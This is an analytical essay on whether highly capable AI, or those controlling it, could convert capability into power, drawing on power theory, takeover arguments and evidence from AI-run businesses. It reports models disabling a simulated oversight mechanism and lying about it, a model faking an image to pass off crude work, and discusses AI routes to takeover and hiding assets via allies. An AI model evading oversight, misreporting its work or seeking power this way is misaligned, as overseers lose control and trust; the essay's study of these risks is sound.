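# How highly capable AI could turn capability into power, and how to judge whether it would

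## What separates capability from power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform most people at many kinds of mental work, and the companies that build them expect further gains. How much power these systems, or the people who direct them, could draw from that ability is a separate question, and researchers disagree sharply about it. The question bears on two dangers: takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humanity for their own aims, and power concentration, in which a few people gain lasting control over what everyone else can decide. Both are harder to judge because people use the word "powerful" both for being good at things and for being able to make things happen.

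A finance ministry might employ an economist who forecasts currency crises better than anyone else in the country, but whom nobody has to obey. Her forecasting skill is a capability, which is what a person or system can do when given a task, tools and permission, as measured by tests. Her forecasts alone change nothing. The minister's trust in her is a power resource, which is anything an actor can use to influence others, such as money, weapons, information or office. She has a little power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, because she can publish a paper and end an argument in her own department. When the minister cuts spending on her advice, though he would rather not, she has power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

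A route is a chain of steps by which capability could become power. For example, an adviser's good forecasts might earn a minister's trust, the minister might then stop checking the adviser's calculations, and the adviser might end up in effect writing the budget. Friction is anything that slows or blocks a step, such as a law that reserves the budget for parliament, a rival adviser, the minister's vanity, or the two years it takes for a forecast to come true.

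Like the economist, an AI model that only answers questions can recommend actions but not execute them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws this distinction and notes that permission to execute removes a chance for somebody to review the decision first. The paper also warns against judging a system's influence by the formal rules. A system may have technical access beyond its authorisation, or it may sway the person who holds the authority, and a reviewer who approves everything offers little protection. The paper defines "effective power" as P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η), where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination and coupling with other actors and systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. Nobody has measured F, and the formula does not require every term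 to be present. It is useful as a reminder that a test score is evidence about c and very little else.

As of December 2026, capability (c) is high but uneven. The best models work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which still leaves more than half the projects below professional standard. More than a billion people use AI.

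AI's power is so far less impressive than its capability. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five kinds: economic, authoritative, physical, epistemic (deciding what serves as fact) and narrative (shaping how people interpret the facts). It finds AI's present power most obvious in the last two, which are the kinds an adviser has.

### Who would hold the power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The newcomers might have hostile intentions of their own. They might obey a dictator or a company. Or they might take part in the economy peacefully and still upend it because they are so good at everything.

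Those worries differ in who would hold the power. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, starts with no office, no legal standing and a strong reason to hide. The controllers of an obedient AI, such as company leaders, officials or commanders, start with the legal authority and money they already have, and gain a workforce that does not refuse orders. There may also be no power-holder, because people can hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back, without anyone seizing power. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

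The same evidence can point in opposite directions depending on whether the concern is a misaligned AI or the people who control an AI. A test showing that a model reliably follows orders is reassuring about misalignment but, if anything, slightly worrying about the controllers.

### Does intelligence confer power?

The argument that capability would bring power usually starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and that chimpanzees would lose a fight against us even if they united and matched our numbers. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could win against humanity. The argument doesn't require knowing how it would win. Someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves,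 or they would be as good as he is, but they can predict the result. This reasoning works only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprising winning moves. AISafety.info says the real world easily meets this condition, and lists markets, persuasion, hacking and new weapons among the areas where such moves might be found.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues against equating intelligence with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people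 to cooperate. An American president is powerful because the office gets its authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's gifts, but claims that training systems to be very good at coding and similar work does not push them strongly in that direction.

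Part of this disagreement is about definitions. AISafety.info defines intelligence as any traits that go into making effective decisions, which makes its link to power nearly true by definition. Under Patel's narrower definition, the link is an empirical claim, and the human evidence for it is poor. But humans differ from one another in ability far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so we cannot infer from the careers of physicists and presidents what a much larger gap would do.

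The chimpanzee comparison also has problems. Chimpanzees did not build humans, do not own the buildings humans live in and cannot switch humans off, so their position differs from that of people with AI. A single human dropped into a forest with nothing also would not rule the chimpanzees there. Human dominance came from language, inherited tools and cooperation in large groups, so the example supports Patel nearly as well as it supports the other side.

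In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly divide intelligence into capability and power, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from any effect on society, because both benefits and risks depend on somebody deploying the system.

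A good reply to Patel is that if cooperation is the source of power, AI may have an unusual amount of it, because a company can run many copies of one trained model at once. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates how many copies could run of an AI that merely matches a human working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it, so on the estimates Karnofsky borrows, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Amodei expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and able to collaborate when needed.

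Copying removes a bottleneck for human organisations, which spend much of their effort recruiting, training and checking up on people, because copies of a model arrive with the same skills. But Patel describes acceptance by outsiders as well as cooperation inside the group. Banks have to honour a signature, courts have to enforce a contract and soldiers have to take an order. A hundred million copies have no more of that acceptance than one copy has. They also run on computers whose owners can turn them off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but replies that a large population of them would probably find a way around it, for instance through human allies who rent servers on its behalf. That may be right, but it is a guess, and some of the steps could fail. The calculation also assumes that the AIs coordinate with each other against humans, which Karnofsky stipulates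 for the sake of argument.

The copies argument is much stronger when applied to whoever controls the copies. A company that runs a hundred million obedient AI workers already has the authority to sign contracts, the contracts themselves and a lease on the servers. Patel reaches a similar view and expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outthinking the world.

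Some sceptics expect friction to keep capability from becoming power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this position as a series of checkpoints at which humans can stop: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the energy and chips it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to connect the system to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any of the checkpoints after the system exists would hold, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds people at planning and persuasion and so would likely find resources without their help. But this reply infers success from a definition of ability, and that inference is what is in dispute. For example, whether a highly persuasive system could change a central bank's policy depends a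 good deal on how the bank makes decisions.

### Motive and means

Everything so far concerns whether AI would have the means to take power. Writers disagree about whether means or motive is the open question. Karnofsky sets motive aside to argue about means. Amodei does roughly the reverse. He thinks a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world, so the key question is whether it would choose to.

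Many researchers believe that power is a convergent instrumental goal, something useful for so many final aims that an agent would tend to want it whatever else it wanted. Tarsney (2025) examines this motive in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a model of an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's power at any point is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can still bring about. Because the agent's aims are unknown, Tarsney draws its preferences at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

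If one option keeps open every lottery that another offers and adds more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which ones random agents tend to prefer. Agents with different preferences want different kinds of power. One that finds most outcomes fine wants protection against the few terrible ones, while one that finds most outcomes worthless wants the means to reach the few good ones.

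Near-absolute power is the exception, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would tempt most agents. The theory predicts relatively little about a world of many strong actors, where nobody can get close to such power.

So whether an agent would seek power depends partly on whether it could get it. The general argument for expecting power-seeking is strongest when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly everything. The odds of success are therefore worth estimating even for readers who worry mainly about what AI systems will want. From here on, the question is whether an attempt to gain power would succeed, whoever makes it.

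### Three conditions for losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that enables loss of control.

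The capabilities include acting autonomously over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight and making copies of itself on new machines. Researchers have seen fragments of these in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems still fell well short, partly because agents lost track of longer tasks and could not reliably complete steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The point about longer tasks is already out of date. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), reported that both companies have unreleased models that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

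Propensity means that the system uses such abilities against human control, either because somebody instructs it to or because it is misaligned. Misalignment can have ordinary causes. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The deployment environment has three parts: criticality (how important the systems are that the AI touches), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it may do without asking). Most of the power resources and frictions are in this environment rather than in the model. For example, a model with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that the same model lacks as a customer service chatbot. Deployers decide all three, often under commercial pressure to be permissive.

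The scheme is too narrow to be a guide to power in general. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control and largely set aside the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes. The scheme also leaves out the power that AI can give to the people who control it. An AI that helps a general overthrow a government, for example, remains under the general's control throughout.

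An assessment that covers every possible holder of power has to start by defining power, since moving share prices is different from commanding soldiers. It can then trace each route in turn (money, armed force, computer intrusion, delegated decisions, control of the agenda, persuasion and human allies) and identify which institution stands in the way at each step. Next, it has to account for rivals with AI of their own, delays, physical limits, and the size of any one system's lead. The last step is to combine the routes, which cannot simply be added together because money gained on one can pay for the next, and a single obstacle may block several at once.

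## Decide what to count as power

Political theorists have argued about the meaning of power since the 1950s without settling it. Anyone who assesses an AI system has to choose a definition, because the same system can have power under one and not under another. Suppose a housing ministry uses a private company's AI assistant to review proposals such as rent subsidies and limits on second homes. Over a year, the ministry adopts 70% of the measures the assistant recommends and 40% of those it doesn't. The assistant also draws up the shortlist the minister chooses from each month, and officials read its briefing every morning. Whether the assistant has power over the ministry depends on which of these facts count as power.

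### Changing a decision

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), turned the everyday idea of power-over into a measure. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who sends traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers. What matters is the difference A makes to B's behaviour, which Dahl writes as a difference between two probabilities:

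M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so the request gives him no power over Jones's reading. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father's request to stay at home and mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming, the father has the opposite effect to the one he wanted.

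For the housing ministry, M is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. But that figure assumes the recommendations caused the difference. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no good record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote instead. This led to what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon, where a senator who always guesses which way the majority will go, and votes with it, ranks at the top without having influenced anybody.

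The assistant may also be a chameleon. If the company trained it on the ministry's past decisions, it may recommend measures that officials were already going to adopt, in which case the 0.30 reflects its forecasting skill and its power is zero. The ministry could test this by having the assistant assess every measure and hiding a random half of the assessments from officials. If officials adopt 70% of the recommended measures whether or not they see the recommendation, the assistant is only predicting their decisions. If they adopt 70% when they see the recommendation but 55% when they don't, its power over those measures is 0.15, half the original 0.30.

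The order of events also helps show who has power. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's top officials comply whenever the president announces a new policy, but the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. A minister who signs everything can likewise be following the lead of the person or AI system that writes the drafts.

Dahl found no way to add up power of different kinds. He could get each of ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the local police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without treating the two groups and the two responses as comparable. So there is little point in asking whether the housing assistant is more powerful than a system that trades shares. An M of 0.30 over parking rules also matters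 much less than an M of 0.05 over going to war.

### Keeping an issue off the table

Dahl applied his approach to the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). He recorded who won and lost on important decisions and found that different groups prevailed on different issues. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this approach captures only the open face of power, when A takes part in a decision and wins. They argued that power also has a hidden face, when A helps to sustain values and procedures that stop certain issues from coming up. If A does this well enough, researchers have no decision to study.

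Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power. They reply that the commission might equally have had so much power that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to.

In the housing ministry, this objection shifts attention from the recommendations to the shortlist. Suppose the shortlist never includes rent control, because the company told the assistant to leave out measures likely to end up in court. The minister chooses freely among the remaining options and often ignores the assistant's favourite. Dahl's measure, applied to those choices, might be near zero. Bachrach and Baratz would still find considerable agenda control, the power to decide which options are put forward, in what order and with what fallback. Officials may also learn which drafts the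 assistant marks down and stop writing them. Hiding the assistant's assessments would not reveal that effect, because those drafts were never written.

Dahl's formula can still apply despite the objection because, as the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) points out in *Power*, Dahl's definition doesn't require an open conflict. The response x could be "the minister considers rent control" as well as "the minister adopts it". An assessor then has to compare the shortlist with one somebody else drew up from the same proposals, which is feasible but takes more work than counting decisions.

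### Shaping what people want

According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz insisted in their later work that hidden power always involves a grievance, even if the aggrieved never get a hearing. If nobody complains, they thought, an observer cannot tell real agreement from enforced agreement. Lukes thinks their account is incomplete because A can also have power over B by influencing what B wants. The most effective use of power, in his view, prevents conflict from arising at all.

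Suppose that before the assistant arrived, housing officials judged their work by how many overcrowded families they rehoused. The assistant's briefings include the cost of each new home, because that figure is easy to compute, and three years later the officials care mostly about cost and nobody has a grievance. If the ministry now repeats the experiment with hidden recommendations, hiding them will make no difference, because officials already want what the assistant would recommend. M has fallen to zero even though, on Lukes's view, the assistant's influence is now at its greatest.

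The company may not have intended this, but Lukes counts unintended effects as an exercise of power if those responsible could have found out about them. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without checking its safety exercises power over its customers' lives. Cigarette makers did not exercise such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, an AI company exercises power over the ministry if it could measure how its assistant changes officials' priorities but doesn't.

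Critics ask who can decide what people's real interests are. The officials may have changed their minds for good reasons. Nelson Polsby, a political scientist on Dahl's side of the debate, complained that if an analyst may assign real interests to people, the analyst can dismiss their disagreement as false consciousness, and no evidence could prove the analyst wrong. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either somebody has power over them or the theory is wrong, and the observer cannot tell which.

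Lukes replies that it is up to B to identify B's interests, by choosing in conditions that do not depend on A's power. An observer can look for evidence of what B would choose in those conditions. His best case comes from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. US Steel's executives would agree that the pollution was terrible but take no position, and the company's reputation was enough to keep the city from taking up the issue. East Chicago provides evidence of what Gary's citizens might have done without a dominant company. Lukes also looks at what people do when control weakens or they get a chance to escape it, as when Indian Untouchables converted in large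 numbers to religions that preached equality.

Lukes admits that such evidence is never conclusive. Even in the Gary case, he assumes that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air does not cost them their jobs. It is a lot to assume that clean air would cost no jobs in a town that owed its prosperity to one steel company. Still, I would not reject the third kind of power just because it is hard to prove.

 

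The reply works best where nearly everybody wants to avoid the harm and a comparable place has escaped the influence. Researchers could compare the housing ministry with one that has never used the assistant, or switch the assistant off for six months and see whether officials return to their old priorities. If every ministry uses the same few models, researchers will have no unaffected ministry for comparison, so it would help to record what officials care about before the assistant arrives.

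Even good evidence that the assistant changed people's minds may not show that it has power, because it may have changed them with sound arguments. Lukes is torn about whether rational persuasion is power, since A causes B to think differently but B accepts A's reasons freely. He sees no way to resolve this tension. Persuasion experiments can show that a message changed people's opinions without showing whether it did so by giving them good reasons. Lukes originally counted A as exercising power over B only when A acted against B's interests, but by 2005 he accepted that an actor can be powerful by serving other people's interests. An assistant that makes housing policy much better may therefore have a great deal of power.

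### Looking at the organisations involved

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the historical sociologist Michael Mann starts from organisations and distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from supplying meaning, norms and rituals; economic power from organising production and exchange; military power from organised violence; and political power from the state's central regulation of a territory.

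On Mann's account, the assistant has little power of its own. It has some ideological influence through its briefings, but no economic or military power. Its advice has effects because it goes through a ministry that can make binding rules, and the ministry can cancel the contract. The company, however, has economic power over the ministry if the ministry could not replace the assistant without months of disruption. This fits the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that A's power over B grows with B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it needs what A supplies and the harder that is to get elsewhere.

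For the same ministry, then, Dahl's measure gives an M of 0.30 or zero. Bachrach and Baratz would see substantial agenda control, Lukes a possible change of wants, and Mann a company with more power than its product. An assessor can use Mann's list to help identify the organisations that matter, and the other three theories to look inside them for changed decisions, missing options and altered priorities. Dahl's question, what B would have done without A, applies to all of these.

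Lukes argues that saying a person or group has power means holding them responsible, which requires that they could have acted differently. If high rents result from thousands of uncoordinated choices by landlords, lenders and planners, nobody has exercised power by causing them, but politicians who could fix the problem and do not still have power. In gradual disempowerment, a society could similarly lose control to AI without anyone having taken it, even though a few companies and governments had the power to stop the process.

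### Why strong actors lose

Assessments of AI often list resources, such as computing power, money, data and the number of copies of a model a company can run. Scholars of international relations used to assess countries similarly, by counting tanks and warheads, and their predictions often failed. The United States lost in Vietnam to a much weaker opponent, and small allies often get their way with large ones. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), calls this the "paradox of unrealized power".

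When a strong country loses, one explanation is that it had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. Baldwin prefers another explanation, that the analyst wrongly assumed resources useful in one situation would be just as useful in a different one. The loser, he writes, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear-armed aircraft may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in quickly rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

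Which of these explanations is right affects how much power an AI could gain through skill. If strong actors fail mainly because they lack skill, a system with enough skill could turn almost any foothold into power. If they fail because their resources don't suit the situation, extra skill helps much less. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would be excellent for writing software or running a company, but they might be poorly suited to getting a court to recognise a claim to property. A sufficiently clever AI might find a way to change the situation to suit its resources, but that claim needs an argument beyond the number of copies.

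Baldwin therefore insists that any claim about power should specify its scope, the matters on which an actor has power, and its domain, the people over whom the actor has it. Without knowing these, we can't judge whether an actor has enough resources, just as an architect can't tell whether there are enough materials without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. Whether something is a resource at all also depends on its use. Oil and uranium gave nobody power before people had a use for them. Some assets become liabilities in the wrong setting. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose. Similarly, a reputation for breaking into computers might make banks less willing to give an AI system access to theirs.

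The owner of an oilfield can sell it and use the money to buy a factory, but a country with a nuclear deterrent can't exchange it for leadership of the developing world, because political resources have no common currency or standard measure of value. Baldwin accepts that some resources are more widely useful than others, and he expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in many situations. AI systems may well have plenty of time and information. A reputation for keeping promises is harder to get, especially for a system that has to hide what it wants.

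The philosopher Peter Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for equating power with the resources that give rise to it, such as judging an AI company's power by its chips alone. He also warns against the "exercise fallacy", which equates power with its use. Someone commits it by concluding that the company has no power over a ministry because it has never interfered. US Steel had power in Gary even in the years when it did nothing. The political scientist Keith Dowding also warns against mistaking luck for power, since some people regularly get what they want without having the power to bring it about. The chameleon senator is always on the winning side because he votes with the majority, but he would be as helpless as anyone else if the majority turned against his interests.

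### What people would lose

AI can gain power without people losing it. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* shows that a common argument, that AI will gain power and people must therefore lose it, relies on two different meanings of power. The convergent goal that writers on takeover describe is power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while patients gain years of healthy life. Power-over is different because it has to be held over someone.

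Bales distinguishes three things people could suffer:

- **Domination** is being subject to illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent, and for its benefit, does not dominate the players.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

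Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep the Earth and live well on it, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there.

AI systems could dominate people by force only if they were strong enough to control people but still weak enough to gain something from human labour or to fear human resistance. If they were far stronger than that, they would have little reason to control people. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, even though people would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. Without this balance of strength and weakness, an AI system with no interest in controlling people could still leave them without enough to live on by taking land, energy and materials for its own projects.

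How bad things would get depends heavily on the systems' goals. A system that aims only to give good advice on one share trade in the next minute has no use for a government, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, might have a use for nearly everything. Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting it speculative. He grants that the case for radical disempowerment would be fairly strong if AI systems were vastly more capable than people and pursued power without limit.

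His analysis concerns AI systems that act for themselves. People who control AI could dominate others with much less capable systems. A president who already commands the police, and gains AI officers that never refuse an order, does not need a system that outthinks humanity. The president would not need to incapacitate anyone either, since most citizens might go on working, shopping and raising children much as before.

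### Stating a case

The claim that "AI will soon be powerful enough to control governments" can't be assessed, because it leaves out nearly everything that would make it true or false. Dahl's measure requires specifying an actor, a respondent, a response and a means. Baldwin notes that Harold and Margaret Sprout, two earlier scholars of international relations, also wanted the time and place specified. An assessment of AI should also name the actor's opponents, since a ministry that gives in to an unopposed company may resist when a rival supplier or a court takes its side. It should state how long the control lasts, because a company that controls a shortlist for a month has far less power than one that nobody can replace.

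A usable claim can therefore be written in one sentence: *this actor can get these people to do or accept this, by these means, against these opponents, for this long.* In the housing ministry example, the claim might be: "The company can keep rent control off the minister's shortlist, by changing the assistant's instructions, against the wishes of tenants' groups, until somebody compares the shortlist with the full set of proposals."

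## Trace the route through money

Money is the natural place for an AI system or an AI company to start. Baldwin counted it among the few resources that are useful in many situations, and anyone can earn it through ordinary work that nobody objects to. To turn capability into power this way, the AI or company has to earn income from useful work, turn that income into ownership, and use the ownership to control what other people can do. An AI acting for itself faces very different obstacles from an AI company.

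### From useful work to income

The Remote Labor Index, on which the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, also gives some idea of what AI could earn. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built it from 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents work from the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

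The best agent in October 2025, Manus, would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This was lower than its success rate because the jobs it could do paid less than average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The 41.3% is Claude Fable 5.2's result and is exceptional even now, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from better working conditions, as agents in the 2026 tests had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

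An agent pays for the computing in every attempt but earns only on the work a client accepts, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee a profit. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, its 15.8% success rate would have put the cost of each accepted project at about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), while the average project earned a human $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost falls to about $360. These figures overstate the cost, since many attempts finish under the limit, but they suggest that AI freelancing could now be profitable. The profit might not last, because the $633 is what people charged when no machine could do the job. Anyone can rent the same model, so competition would push the price down towards the cost, and most of the gain would go to clients.

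Freelancers also have to find clients, discuss changes with them and get paid. The index doesn't measure any of this, or work in teams. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on tests like this would not imply that AI could do a whole digital job. Buyers can also misjudge what they are getting. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. The evaluators caught this, but a client who looked only at the picture might have paid.

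Trials of AI-run businesses cover some of what the index omits. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, which could see what each item had cost and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the procedures more than the second AI it added as chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A person still had to approve purchases, and staff could still trick the AI shopkeeper, as when one convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

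Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better with the vending machine. A larger business has done worse. In April, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI called Luna. Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September it had $60,000 left and its sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to a reporter who visited the shop, in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

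A café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona started better. It took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS), and Mona sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays one of Mona's mistakes, an order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and computing costs often matched or exceeded the day's sales, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

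None of these trials included a human-run shop for comparison, and many new shops with human managers also lose $40,000 in five months. The trials do show that AI can handle much of the administration of a small business, but they provide no evidence yet that it can build up capital by trading on its own.

### Who owns what an AI earns

The website of Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, calls it "AI-owned" and quotes "Luna, Owner". Luna also told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the store. But Andon Labs signed the lease, according to the trade publication blooloop, and legally employs the staff. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). If Andon Labs closed the shop, Luna would have no claim to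 the stock or the remaining money.

An AI cannot hold legal title to anything, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny it legal personhood. Title matters because if somebody takes an owner's property, a court will order its return and the police will enforce the order. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, since anyone who has the secret key can spend it, with or without legal personhood. But an AI could not sue a thief who took its coins. To turn coins into ordinary money, it would usually need an exchange or a bank, which must by law identify its customers. Greater skill might help an AI complete the forms, but the customer must be a legal person. An AI that used a false name could lose its money as soon as a bank noticed and froze the account.

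Companies are legal persons, so an AI might try to own things through one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a limited liability company with no human members, whose founding agreement delegates its decisions to software. Other scholars dispute this. Even if a court agreed with Bayern, a person would have to set up the company and a bank would have to be willing to serve it.

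More realistically, a person or an existing company would hold the assets on the AI's behalf. The legal owner could keep them, and the AI would have no legal remedy. Suppose an AI earns $100,000 a month and lets the person who holds the money keep a tenth. Once the savings reach $1 million, that person can gain as much by taking them as by staying loyal for more than eight years. The temptation to steal therefore grows with the AI's savings. Spreading the money among many holders would limit the loss from any one theft, but it would also add people who might report the arrangement. An AI acting for itself therefore depends on human allies as soon as it has assets.

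### What an AI company's revenue could buy

An AI company can already own property, hold bank accounts and enforce contracts, so the main uncertainty is how much it could earn. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI might make a small group rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions. It notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

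Suppose an AI company has revenue of $50 billion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the company's revenue equals about 0.04% of it. If revenue tripled every year while world output stayed the same, it would reach 10% in five years:

| Years from now | Annual revenue | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| 1 | $150 billion | 0.13% |
| 2 | $450 billion | 0.4% |
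| 3 | $1.35 trillion | 1.1% |
| 4 | $4.05 trillion | 3.4% |
| 5 | $12.15 trillion | 10% |

Tripling gets harder as a company grows, because it takes $100 billion of new sales in the first year of the table and $8.1 trillion in the fifth. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue only doubled every year, it would reach $1.6 trillion after five years, or 1.3% of world output.

Comparing revenue with world output is also misleading. Output counts only the value that each business adds, while revenue includes money passed on to suppliers, such as the owners of data centres. Customers will pay $12 trillion for AI only if it is worth at least that much to them. The world's workers earn a little over half of world output, so the company would collect the equivalent of about a fifth of all their pay. That could happen if AI replaced a large part of human work, but the company's early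 growth rate is poor evidence that it will.

Revenue also differs from profit. If the company takes in $50 billion and spends $80 billion on computing, staff and research, it can still buy a great deal, but it has to raise the other $30 billion from investors and lenders, who may then demand a say in what it does.

Competition limits profit further. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the newer model scores much higher on most tests. Airlines changed how people travel but have rarely earned their owners much, because rivals flying the same routes keep fares down. AI could similarly transform the economy while its makers keep only a small part of the gains.

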